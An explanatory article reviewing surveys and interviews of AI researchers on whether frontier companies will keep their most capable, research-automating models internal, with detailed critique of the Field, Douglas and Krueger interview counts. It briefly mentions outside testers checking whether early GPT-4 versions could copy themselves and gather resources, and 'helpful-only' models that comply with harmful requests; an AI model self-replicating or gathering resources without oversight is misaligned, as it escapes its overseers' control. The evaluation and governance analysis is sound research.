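# Surveys of AI researchers on whether the most advanced systems will remain internal to companies

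## What does it mean for an AI system to stay inside a company?

Staff at the companies that build the most capable AI models may use a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside can try it. Some researchers expect this gap to widen, and some think the best future systems may never reach the public at all. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. They use "frontier AI company" only for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. How to interpret the answers depends a good deal on what "internal" means, because people use the word for several different arrangements.

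### From training to release

GPT-4 is an example of the usual path from training to release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks and testing, describes two stages of training. In the first, a model practises predicting the next word on a large body of internet text. In the second, the company adjusts it to produce the kind of answer human raters prefer. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. That month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to attack the model and look for flaws, which the industry calls red teaming. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain the model and build monitoring around it before launching it in March 2023.

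Staff can use a model before this process ends. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary on the European Union's AI law, collects what companies have disclosed about such use. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots (saved intermediate versions) of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and more staff used it over time. It also used versions of Opus 4.7 well before release, and OpenAI has mentioned using a version of GPT-5.5 internally before it was final. Training, testing and everyday use overlap, so there is no single day on which a model becomes "finished but unreleased".

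Keeping an AI system inside a company is commonly called internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, consider this too narrow, because a model that anyone can buy may also be working on its developer's training code with privileges no customer has. They therefore count every model that does such privileged work inside a company, whether or not the public can also use it.

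That definition is sensible for their purpose, which is to decide what companies should disclose about risky uses. It is less useful for asking whether the best systems will stay inside companies, because it can include models that are also on public sale. The narrower sense, in which the company can use the model but the public and ordinary customers cannot, works better for that question. Even then, outside testers and the state may get access. Field and colleagues note that when their interviewees said "internal", they generally meant that a company would withhold a model from public or commercial release, not necessarily from government agencies.

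### What companies use internal models for

Much of the work that AI systems do inside companies is ordinary. Pistillo mentions their use in legal and personnel departments, and programmers were early users. Stix and colleagues cite a report that Google generated more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. They also mention TestGen-LLM, a code-generating tool that Meta used only internally, for Instagram and Facebook.

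Frontier companies are distinctive in using their systems for research on AI itself. Charnock and colleagues list machine learning engineering, generating training data, testing other models, safety research and maintaining the underlying infrastructure. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic has written that staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of that model's development. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target of March 2028 for "a true automated AI researcher".

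A model can also have access to far more inside the company than when customers use it. This may include code, experiments, user data and large amounts of computing power. How much access companies actually grant is unclear. Stix and colleagues, writing in April 2025, found no public evidence on it, and they explicitly present their description of what internal systems could access as conjecture.

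### Why research-capable models matter most

A research-capable model is one that can contribute meaningfully to building frontier models. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees this definition under the acronym ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". They took the acronym from the researcher Daniel Eth, who defines it much more strictly as a system that could substitute for any remote research worker at the leading companies. They loosened the definition to avoid steering interviewees towards one scenario, but if Amodei's description of Claude is right, models arguably meet it already. Models did not yet meet Eth's definition in May 2026, when Pistillo wrote that fully automating AI research was not yet feasible.

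These models matter more than others because they help build the next model. Suppose a company finishes a model that makes its researchers noticeably faster. If it sells access immediately, researchers at rival companies get faster too, and the companies' relative positions change little. If it keeps the model to itself, only its own researchers speed up. Their next model arrives sooner, is better at research, and speeds them up again. With each round, the company has more to lose by sharing. This doesn't happen with an image generator, for example, which earns very little unless people use it.

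Stix and colleagues project that a company could go from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. At that point, the income from selling access to the model might look small beside the value of what it could do inside the company, and the company furthest ahead would be best placed to extend its lead. Whether this feedback loop would run so fast depends on how much of the research a model can take over, and on whether limited computing power or data would slow it down even if the model were very capable. But the weaker claim, that keeping a research-capable model internal brings an advantage that keeping other products internal does not, doesn't depend on such large numbers.

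### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems into six levels of release instead of treating each as either released or secret. It draws on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022 and places each according to how its developer first released it, so some have since moved to a different level.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example in Solaiman |
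|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know that the system exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Get access in steps over a period | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Use the model through an interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes adapt the model | GPT-3 |
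| Downloadable | Run the model themselves, if they have the hardware | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Download everything, training data included | GPT-J, BLOOM |

In the middle of this range, a developer separately decides whether to open hosted, API or downloadable access to everyone or to gate it. Limited release means gated access, in which selected customers, partners or testers can use the model but the general public cannot.

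Making a system more open makes it easier for outsiders to audit but harder for anyone to control its use, while making it more closed leaves more power with the developer. Solaiman found that after the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, developers increasingly closed or limited access to language models, and that the more powerful models from large companies tended to be closed. Developers do not always get the level of access they choose. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and all that anyone needs to run it) leaked 12 days after the first stage.

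The gradient describes access to individual systems. A frontier company can run a popular public service on one model while keeping a stronger one fully closed, so knowing whether the company is "open" in Solaiman's sense is not enough to determine whether its best system is internal.

### Four things "remain internal" can mean

In the mildest case, the company uses and tests the model for a while and then releases it. GPT-4 is the standard example. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch, partly because it worried that releasing GPT-4 would make rivals race and cut corners. Expert forecasters it hired to study this predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect, but OpenAI did not wait that long. Stix and colleagues cite the case as six months in which GPT-4 was available internally. That is reasonable, but OpenAI describes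 the period as one of testing and repair, so the case isn't evidence that the company spent it exploiting a private advantage.

The second possibility is limited release, which can overlap with delay, as it did for OpenAI's Voice Engine. Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company first developed it in late 2022 and tested it internally. In September 2023 it began to power the voice feature of ChatGPT, but only with a fixed set of voices made with professional actors. Two months later outside developers got six preset voices. OpenAI gave the ability to clone any voice only to a small group of trusted partners, and announced it in March 2024, more than a year after building the model. In the announcement, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic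 Voices* (2024), the company wrote that it was choosing to preview the technology but not release it widely.

It would be hard to say in one word whether Voice Engine "remained internal", because the public got part of the model after a delay and some partners got the rest. Stix and colleagues say that it became publicly available in early 2024, but that is true of the preview at most. The technology site BGR reported in 2025, more than a year after the announcement, that only a short list of partners could use the cloning tool.

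The preset voices are also a simple case of the third possibility, in which a company releases a weaker version and keeps the full one. A common way to do this with language models is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model picks up much of the stronger one's ability and costs less to run. One of the doctoral students whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to train a large base model, never release it, and distil it into the cheaper models that customers use. Rivals can also distil a public model if they collect enough of its outputs, which the student gave as a reason for holding the original back. The weaker version need not be smaller. Stix and colleagues describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Companies use these in research and sell versions that refuse harmful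 requests.

Finally, a company may never release a system in any form. Stix and colleagues think it likely that companies will use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, and possible that some of these will stay internal until they are retired. Their clearest example is Safe Superintelligence, which announced in 2024 that it planned to make only one product, an AI far beyond human ability. If it keeps to that plan, it won't release any of the systems it builds before then.

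Until a company releases a system, outsiders can't tell whether it is delaying the release for a long time or keeping the system internal permanently. The consequences are very different, though. A six-month delay leaves the public six months behind, but if a company never releases its best system and uses it to build the next one, nobody outside can measure how far behind the public is.

### What surveys and interviews can show

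A researcher who predicts that the best models will "stay internal" could mean any of these arrangements, and whether the answer makes clear which one depends on how the question is asked.

In a survey, many people answer the same fixed questions. If they are a random sample of a group, the share who choose an answer estimates the share in the whole group, and the estimate becomes more precise as more people respond. For an even split, the usual margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way with 25 respondents, and about 3 with 1,000. But researchers can't use fixed questions to follow up on what someone meant, so the same ticked box could mean that a system stays internal for six months or forever.

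In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from a prepared list of questions but is free to follow up. This method works well for learning people's reasons and the conditions they attach to their answers, such as "this company would, that one wouldn't". But each interview takes most of an hour, so studies include few people, and the questions vary somewhat from person to person. Field and colleagues used this method with people they had not chosen at random, and they make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers. Even a margin of 20 points would understate the uncertainty in their percentages, because it assumes a random sample.

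Studies of this kind often report transcript counts, meaning the number of interviews in which a theme came up. If industrial espionage comes up in 8 of 25 interviews, the other 17 people may agree that it matters, disagree, or never have thought about it. Readers can't tell which, because the interviewers didn't ask them. The number who agree could also be lower than 8, since a person can raise a theme in order to dismiss it.

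## Which surveys have asked AI researchers about secrecy?

The 25 interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger appear to be the only study in which anyone asked AI researchers directly whether companies will keep their most capable systems internal. Several surveys have reached far more people, over 4,000 in one case, but they covered other topics, such as when AI will outperform human workers or how much of their work researchers should share. The evidence on what researchers expect therefore depends mostly on how Field and colleagues chose their interviewees and worded the question.

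### Who took part in the 2025 interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them. They found seven through the research literature, eight through conference workshops, and ten through networks and referrals. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and ended with a request for the names of other researchers who might see things differently or who had thought deeply about the subject.

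Of the 25 interviewees, seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so in the past. Including these 11 people is an advantage because they have seen how such companies treat a new model. Of the rest, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. Surveys that recruit researchers through their published papers reach mostly academics. In the largest one discussed below, only 23% of respondents worked in industry or government.

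The sample, however, is small and partly self-selected. People who agree to spend an hour talking about AI automating AI research probably take the idea more seriously than people who ignore the invitation. Field and colleagues tried to offset this by seeking out contrarian views. That widened the range of opinion, but the balance of opinion among the 25 interviewees still partly reflects whom they invited.

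Before each interview, Field told participants that they were answering for themselves and not necessarily for their employers. Field also promised them anonymity and gave them 48 hours to change or withdraw an answer. Employees of frontier companies may know about release plans they aren't free to discuss, and anonymity makes it easier for them to be candid. Even so, their answers are personal expectations and can't be taken as company decisions.

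### What question 8 asked

The interviews were semi-structured, with 14 core questions and optional follow-ups. Question 8, on secrecy, began, "Suppose we develop AI systems that can significantly accelerate AI R&D". The interviewer then asked whether organisations would deploy these models or keep them internal, and what they would use them for, such as making money or doing more research. Question 9 was about whether the interviewee's colleagues discussed such things, with follow-ups on whether these discussions were thought experiments or serious planning.

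The word "suppose" makes question 8 conditional, so a researcher who expects such systems in 2027 could give the same answer as one who expects them in 2060. A forecast would require both the chance that such systems exist by some date and the chance that companies keep them internal if they do. A researcher who puts the first at 40% and the second at 75% thinks there is a 30% chance of both. Question 8 is about the second and does not ask for a number.

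It is also unclear when the condition would be met. Question 8 is about systems that "significantly accelerate" research, which seems a somewhat higher bar than the "meaningful" contribution in Field and colleagues' definition of a research-capable model. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, mentions a report by Anthropic that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, though Anthropic adds that this probably doesn't make them eight times as productive. People would disagree about whether that is already a significant acceleration.

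Question 8 also leaves out several details that a forecaster would want:

- It has no time frame.
- It refers to "organizations" in general, although an interviewee might expect Meta to behave differently from OpenAI.
- It doesn't say whether release to a few selected customers counts as deployment.
- It doesn't say who is outside, though interviewees generally had the public in mind, not government agencies.

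Follow-up questions could settle some of this, but not in the same way for every interviewee.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before question 8, the interviewer asked about AI 2027, a published scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a year. The interviewer also asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI ever faster. Secrecy would be most valuable to a company in these circumstances, so having just discussed them could nudge someone towards answering "internal". But two interviewees brought up companies keeping their models internal, as a sign to watch for, before they reached the question.

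### How the answers became categories

Field and colleagues used an AI model to help classify the interviewees' answers, and they published an example of the prompt. In it, they instructed the model to find every passage about deployment, copy out the relevant quotations, and assign the interviewee to one of four categories: no clear position, expects internal deployment, uncertain or conditional, or expects public deployment. The model also had to note whether the interviewee had stated the position explicitly or only implied it.

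Field alone developed the codes for the study. Normally a second person codes the same transcripts independently, and the researchers report how often the two agree. Field and colleagues did not calculate this agreement rate, so we don't know how much the totals depend on one reader's judgement.

The categories also fit some plausible answers poorly. Suppose an interviewee expects a company to keep its strongest model and sell a weaker version distilled from it. One reader might count that as internal deployment because the best system stays inside, another as conditional, and a third as public deployment because customers get a version of the model. Someone who expects a year's delay followed by full release is equally hard to classify. Classifying such answers differently could change the study's headline figure, that 17 of 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for internal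 use.

### Earlier interviews about automating AI research

Two earlier groups also interviewed researchers about AI that does AI research, but focused on what such systems could do and how much they would speed up progress.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, a research institute. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories. Owen asked them to describe a typical day's work and say which tasks AI might automate in the next five years. The interviewees then looked at two example tests for AI systems. One requires the system to modify the architecture of an existing model, retrain it and report the results, and the other requires it to find a bug in code that runs on graphics chips.

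All eight participants expected automation over the five years to centre on writing and debugging code rather than coming up with hypotheses or interpreting results. They disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought AI agents would write and run experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

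Owen's interview outline contains no question about release or secrecy, but the study helps interpret question 8 because it shows how much researchers can disagree about when that question's supposition will come true. Some of the predictions also quickly became outdated. Field describes a system built by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent repeatedly changes some code, trains a model, and decides whether to keep the change. That is close to what Owen's two optimists had in mind, and it arrived within about two years.

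For the other study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024. They asked the researchers to imagine a company that AI had already fully automated. Each employee is replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast as a human, so the company has 900 times as much intellectual labour. The interviewees thought that AI progress might then be 2 to 20 times faster. Most of them named computing power as the main limit, because even a very fast researcher has to wait for experiments to run.

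This scenario assumes part of the answer to question 8. Leibowich and his co-authors assumed that companies would use their AI systems primarily for AI research, and they acknowledged that this might be wrong. They also listed the extent of deployment and the concentration of power among the important factors they had not examined. One interviewee suggested that a company would put some of its agents to economically valuable work to pay for more computing power. The company could earn money this way without letting anyone else use the model.

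### What researchers think people should share

The large survey that comes closest to asking about secrecy was run in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey.

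One question was about pre-publication review, in which an institution seriously discusses the ethical implications of work before publishing it. 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions, including companies, should do this for work with some chance of harmful effects, but only 20% agreed strongly. Support for review doesn't imply support for secrecy, since reviewers may well decide to publish everything.

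Another question was about how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each respondent saw three of seven parts, chosen at random, and picked one of six answers for each, ranging from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Respondents chose the strictest answer 84% of the time for a high-level description of the methods, but only 22% of the time for the trained model itself.

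The typical view was that researchers should be encouraged to share the trained model but not required to, so the remaining 78% were not all in favour of keeping models private. Each person saw only three of the seven items, so at most about 225 people can have judged this one, which gives the 22% figure a margin of error of at least five percentage points.

The larger problem is that both questions are about what people should do. A researcher can believe that companies should share every model and still expect them to share none. We could infer expectations from these answers only by assuming that companies do what conference authors think they should, and there is little reason to assume that.

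In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and industry researchers on sharing, but that agreement may not have lasted. Field and colleagues found a clear divide between academics and frontier company staff on a different question, whether AI could soon automate its own development. The 2019 survey also predates most of the commercial market in language models. At that time, a "trained model" would often have accompanied a paper, and withholding it would have denied other researchers a chance to replicate the work, whereas a trained model may now be a company's main product.

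### What the largest surveys ask

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an overview of forecasting methods, counts two series among the major surveys of experts, one run by the research group AI Impacts and the other by the Forecasting Research Institute. None of the questions that AI Impacts and a University College London team report for their surveys asks whether companies will keep their best systems internal. No such question is known from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel either.

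AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected predictions from 2,778 researchers about human-level AI, its likely effects, and when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. The instructions told respondents not to consider companies' decisions. They were to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, and to "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to". For human-level AI, the instructions told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

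These instructions are sensible for a survey about technical progress, because they stop respondents from mixing two predictions. But they also mean a milestone could count as reached when only a company's own staff knew about it, or even before anyone had built the system. A forecast that AI will be able to do something by 2030 is therefore not a forecast that the public will be able to use it by then.

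AI Impacts asked 299 respondents about a feedback loop that would give companies a reason for secrecy. The argument was that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely. The question did not mention who would have access to such systems. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 survey, covers similar subjects: when AI will reach human level, how quickly it will progress, and how good or bad the consequences may be.

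The 2023 survey also shows how much wording can matter. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The two questions sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Question 8 might likewise get different answers if it asked, say, whether ordinary customers will be able to buy the best model.

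In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the University College London team of O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoided forecasts. They argue that surveys of predictions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024 they collected 4,260 usable responses, mostly about attitudes. The item closest to secrecy was the statement that advanced AI models should be open-source, which most respondents agreed with. The survey did not define "open-source", and the statement is again about what should happen, not what respondents expect.

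They also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. None of the categories is for models that companies withhold. The nearest is a lack of clarity about how developers build and use their models, which accounts for 0.6% of answers, or roughly 20 people. This is weak evidence about how much researchers care, because someone who named misinformation as their greatest worry might also worry about secrecy. It does suggest that few researchers in 2024 considered unreleased models a top concern.

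More than three-quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The team expects researchers to become harder to hear from as companies, which have reasons to be secretive, come to dominate the field. I expect this to affect surveys about secrecy more than most, because the people who know most about unreleased models have the strongest obligations to keep quiet.

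The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, along with superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and members of the public, on questions with clear outcomes. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by a benchmark run by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028.

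METR's benchmark can only include models that METR has been able to test, so it would not show if a company passed the eight-hour mark with a model METR never saw. Forecasters who expect more secrecy might reasonably give a later date even if they expect the same technical progress, and it isn't clear from the answers which of them reasoned this way.

| Study | Who took part | Closest question to secrecy | What the answers record |
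|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 interviews | 25 researchers | Will organisations deploy research-accelerating models or keep them internal? | Expectations, supposing such models exist |
| Owen | 8 researchers and engineers | Which research tasks might AI automate within five years? | Expectations about capability |
| Forethought | 5 researchers | How much faster would a fully automated company make progress? | Estimates for an imagined scenario |
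| Zhang and colleagues | 524 researchers | How openly should researchers share a trained model? | Opinions about good practice |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 researchers | When could a leading laboratory build this, whether or not it chose to? | Expectations about capability |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 researchers | Should advanced models be open-source? | Opinions about good practice |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, superforecasters and the public | When will a model pass a mark on METR's benchmark? | Expectations about measured performance |

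### What has appeared since the interviews

No newer survey seems to include a direct question on the subject. Field published another article on it in August 2026, based on the same 25 interviews. The article breaks down the answers to question 8 more fully than the original paper, but it can't show whether anyone has changed their mind.

It also mentions that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed an open statement after the interviews. They warned that their companies "could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

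An open statement is not a survey, and the 1,224 signatures don't show what share of employees hold the view, because people who disagree don't sign. The passages Field quotes are also about the pace of development, not about who will get to use the resulting systems. But the statement is relevant to the condition in question 8. In 2025 the interviewer had to ask researchers to suppose that AI could significantly speed up AI research. Many people at the companies now think this may be close, so anyone repeating the interviews could ask researchers what their employers plan to do with such a system.

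## How many researchers expect the best systems to stay internal?

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and give two different counts of how many expected the best systems to stay internal. The count is 17 of 25 in their abstract but 10 of 20 in their results, and they don't explain the difference. This matters because people who cite a study often take their figure from the abstract, and only the abstract's figure suggests a clear majority.

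### Two counts that don't match

Field and colleagues count 20 interviewees who clearly addressed what companies would do with research-capable models. Ten expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The other five interviewees had no clear opinion.

Of the six interviewees who gave mixed answers, three said that the outcome would differ from company to company, and some thought it would depend on whether governments intervened. In the 2026 article, Field describes this group as expecting a hybrid, such as companies selling a distilled model while keeping the strongest one, but saying that the outcome depends on the company is not the same as predicting a hybrid.

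In the abstract, Field and colleagues write that 17 of 25 participants expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use at AI companies or governments". This figure doesn't appear in the results, and it can't come from simply regrouping the clear answers. Getting from 10 to 17 takes seven more people. Adding all five interviewees who had no clear opinion brings the total to only 15, so at least two of the seven must have given mixed answers. Adding all six mixed answers instead brings it to 16, so at least one must have had no clear opinion. (This assumes that none of the four who expected public release are among the 17, which would be odd.)

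The wording may explain this, though that is conjecture. "Increasingly reserved" describes a trend, and a person could expect companies to hold back each new model longer than the last without expecting them to keep any model internal forever. "Advanced coding" also covers more systems than the research-capable models in the results.

The words "or governments" could also explain some of the difference. One employee of a frontier AI company predicted that "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them". Field and colleagues list this among the arguments for public deployment, because the government might stop a company from keeping such a model to itself. But the government could just as easily keep the model after a raid. Someone who expected that outcome might belong with the mixed answers in the results and with the 17 in the abstract.

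The doctoral student who expected companies to keep a large base model and distil it into cheaper ones is another borderline case. Field and colleagues quote this answer twice, once to show that a choice between "internal" and "public" is too simple, and once to support the view that companies will keep their models internal. Both uses are reasonable. But if Field and colleagues were as inconsistent when counting such answers, a handful would be enough to produce the mismatch.

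It could also be a copying mistake, though nothing in the paper shows that it is. The number 17 appears twice in the results for unrelated findings. 17 participants described a similar path from coding assistants to autonomous researchers, and the fear that society would adapt too slowly appeared in 17 transcripts.

The count of 10 out of 20 is the better one to cite because Field and colleagues explain what it refers to and publish the prompt behind it. Field also used the 50% and 20% figures in the later article and left out 17 of 25. However, Field writes in that article that "most" of the 20 expect AI systems to be increasingly hidden from the public. Since 10 out of 20 is only half, Field may still have had the broader prediction in mind.

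Only four of the 25 interviewees clearly expected companies to release their research-capable models publicly. Even if all five people without a clear opinion privately agreed with them, the total would be nine, which is still a minority.

### How Field and Claude sorted the answers

Field and colleagues quantified the interviews in two ways. Field read the transcripts, tagged recurring ideas and grouped related tags into themes, which produced the transcript counts. For the paper's four charts, including the one on deployment, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted the interviewees into categories. It processed each anonymised transcript in a separate session, so one person's answers could not affect how it read another's.

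The two procedures can give different results for the same transcript. One interviewee from a nonprofit said that "internal-only deployments might happen, and that is a big risk factor". A reader looking for themes would probably tag this as a mention of internal deployment. Claude had to choose one overall position, and "might" suggests the category for uncertain or conditional answers. If the 17 in the abstract is a count of themes and the 10 in the results is a count of positions, we would expect the 17 to be larger. Field and colleagues don't say which procedure produced the 17, so this is also conjecture.

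The published prompt unnecessarily includes the type of organisation each interviewee worked for, which shows whether an ambiguous answer came from a professor or a frontier company employee. If Claude associated an expectation of secrecy with company researchers but not academics, it could have interpreted unclear answers accordingly, making the groups look more different than they are. Field and colleagues also do not report how many of the 20 positions Claude marked as only implied.

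Other researchers have tested how well language models do this kind of work. Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared two OpenAI models with human coding of transcripts in physics education. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two raters would get by luck:

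κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 20 answers, and each puts half under "internal", 30% under "mixed" and 20% under "public". They would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the answers by chance. If they actually agree on 15 of the 20, or 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.6.

Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" agreement. After tuning the prompts and settings, Borse and colleagues reached that level on three themes but only moderate agreement on a fourth. As the example shows, two raters with a kappa of about 0.6 can still disagree on five of 20 people.

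Prompts can make a large difference. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) tested ChatGPT on categories that people had already established and found that the choice of prompting strategy significantly changed how the model classified cases. The best strategy gave the right category 77.5% of the time. At that rate, a model would misplace four or five of 20 answers.

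These tests used other models and other material, so Claude may have done better or worse on the interviews. Errors in opposite directions would also partly cancel out. But in a sample this small, moving two people from "mixed" to "internal" would raise the headline figure from 50% to 60%, and the reverse would lower it to 40%. The study has small inconsistencies elsewhere. For example, Field counts 21 interviewees who clearly addressed whether there is a clear path to automating AI research, but the groups in the paper's chart on that question add up to 22.

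Field and colleagues do not report checking Claude's classifications against a person's. It may be too late to do so, because Field told participants before each interview that the team would delete even the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete.

### Answers by affiliation

According to the chart by Field and colleagues, the 20 people whose answers Claude could classify were six academics, five current and four former employees of frontier AI companies, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. The other five interviewees were therefore three of the nine academics and two of the seven current employees.

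So nearly half of the clear answers came from people who had worked at a frontier company, but the groups are too small to compare with one another. For example, if four of the five current employees and only two of the six academics had expected internal use (these numbers are invented), the groups would look sharply divided. Yet if being an employee or an academic made no difference, randomly shuffling the same 11 answers between the groups would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

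The quotations don't suggest a neat split either. The startup founder among the interviewees thought people "overrate the chances" of companies keeping such models secret, and a current employee of a frontier company argued that companies have strong incentives to trade with the rest of the world.

### What these numbers would mean in a random sample

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) called the interviews a "survey" of 25 AI experts and reported that all but two said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues made the weaker claim that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as if it were a natural consequence of automation. They also found scepticism about explosive growth in 16 of the transcripts.

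Still, it is useful to ask how much we would learn from these answers if they did come from a survey with a random sample. A common tool for small samples is the Wilson interval. It contains every true share that is reasonably compatible with the result. If p is the share in the sample, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

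If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For the interviews, the formula gives the following:

| Expectation | Count | Share | 95% interval if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will keep research-capable models internal | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% |
| Mixed or conditional | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15–52% |
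| Companies will release research-capable models publicly | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |
| Companies or governments will increasingly reserve advanced systems for themselves | 17 of 25 | 68% | 48–83% |

Even a perfectly random sample would not settle whether a third or two-thirds of researchers expect companies to keep these models internal. A result of 17 out of 25 would not quite establish a majority, because the interval extends just below 50%.

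The ten-to-four lead for "internal" is also uncertain. Even if researchers who took a side were evenly divided, a random sample of 14 would split 10 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

However, sampling error can't explain why the paper's two counts differ, because both describe the same interviewees. The difference must come from what Field and Claude counted, or from a mistake.

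### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The intervals account only for random sampling error, but the interviewees were not a random sample. Only 14% of the people who received an invitation took part. If none of the other 157 expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, the share among everyone invited would be about 5%, and if all of them did, it would be about 92%. Both extremes are implausible, but a moderate difference between those who took part and those who did not is plausible. For example, if 30% of the people who did not take part expected internal use, the share among everyone invited would be 31%, not 50%.

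The invitation list was also far from representative of AI researchers. Field and colleagues looked for people to invite by searching the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". They also drew on workshops, including one called Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision, and on personal contacts, some of whom came from MATS, a training programme in AI safety research that funded the study.

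This probably raised the share who expect internal use. Someone who studies self-improving AI is more likely than most to think that a model capable of research would be extremely valuable to its owner. Field and colleagues also found that interviewees who expected internal deployment tended to be more concerned about oversight and the lack of outside scrutiny. If those concerns are more common among people with ties to AI safety, recruiting through a safety programme would bring in more people who expect internal deployment. The search for contrarians lowered the share, but there is no way to tell by how much.

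Referrals also mean that the answers may not be independent. Interviewees generally reported that their colleagues shared their views, and people who recommend each other have often heard the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. If this made the 20 clear answers only as informative as 12 independent ones, the interval for internal use would widen from 30–70% to about 25–75%.

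There may be no meaningful percentage to estimate for researchers in general. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues, "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about this problem". In these interviews, one person in five had no clear opinion about deployment, even after a conversation devoted to the subject. That group could be much larger in a random sample of all AI researchers, and many of the others would be forming an opinion only when asked.

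### What 25 interviews are good for

A small sample is much better for finding out which arguments exist than for measuring how many people accept them. If one researcher in ten would raise a particular reason for keeping models internal, the chance of hearing it at least once in 25 random interviews is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. For a reason that only 3% would raise, the chance is about 53%. Interviews on this scale should therefore turn up most of the common arguments and miss many of the rare ones. These figures again assume random sampling, but an argument is worth considering however the researcher who made it was chosen.

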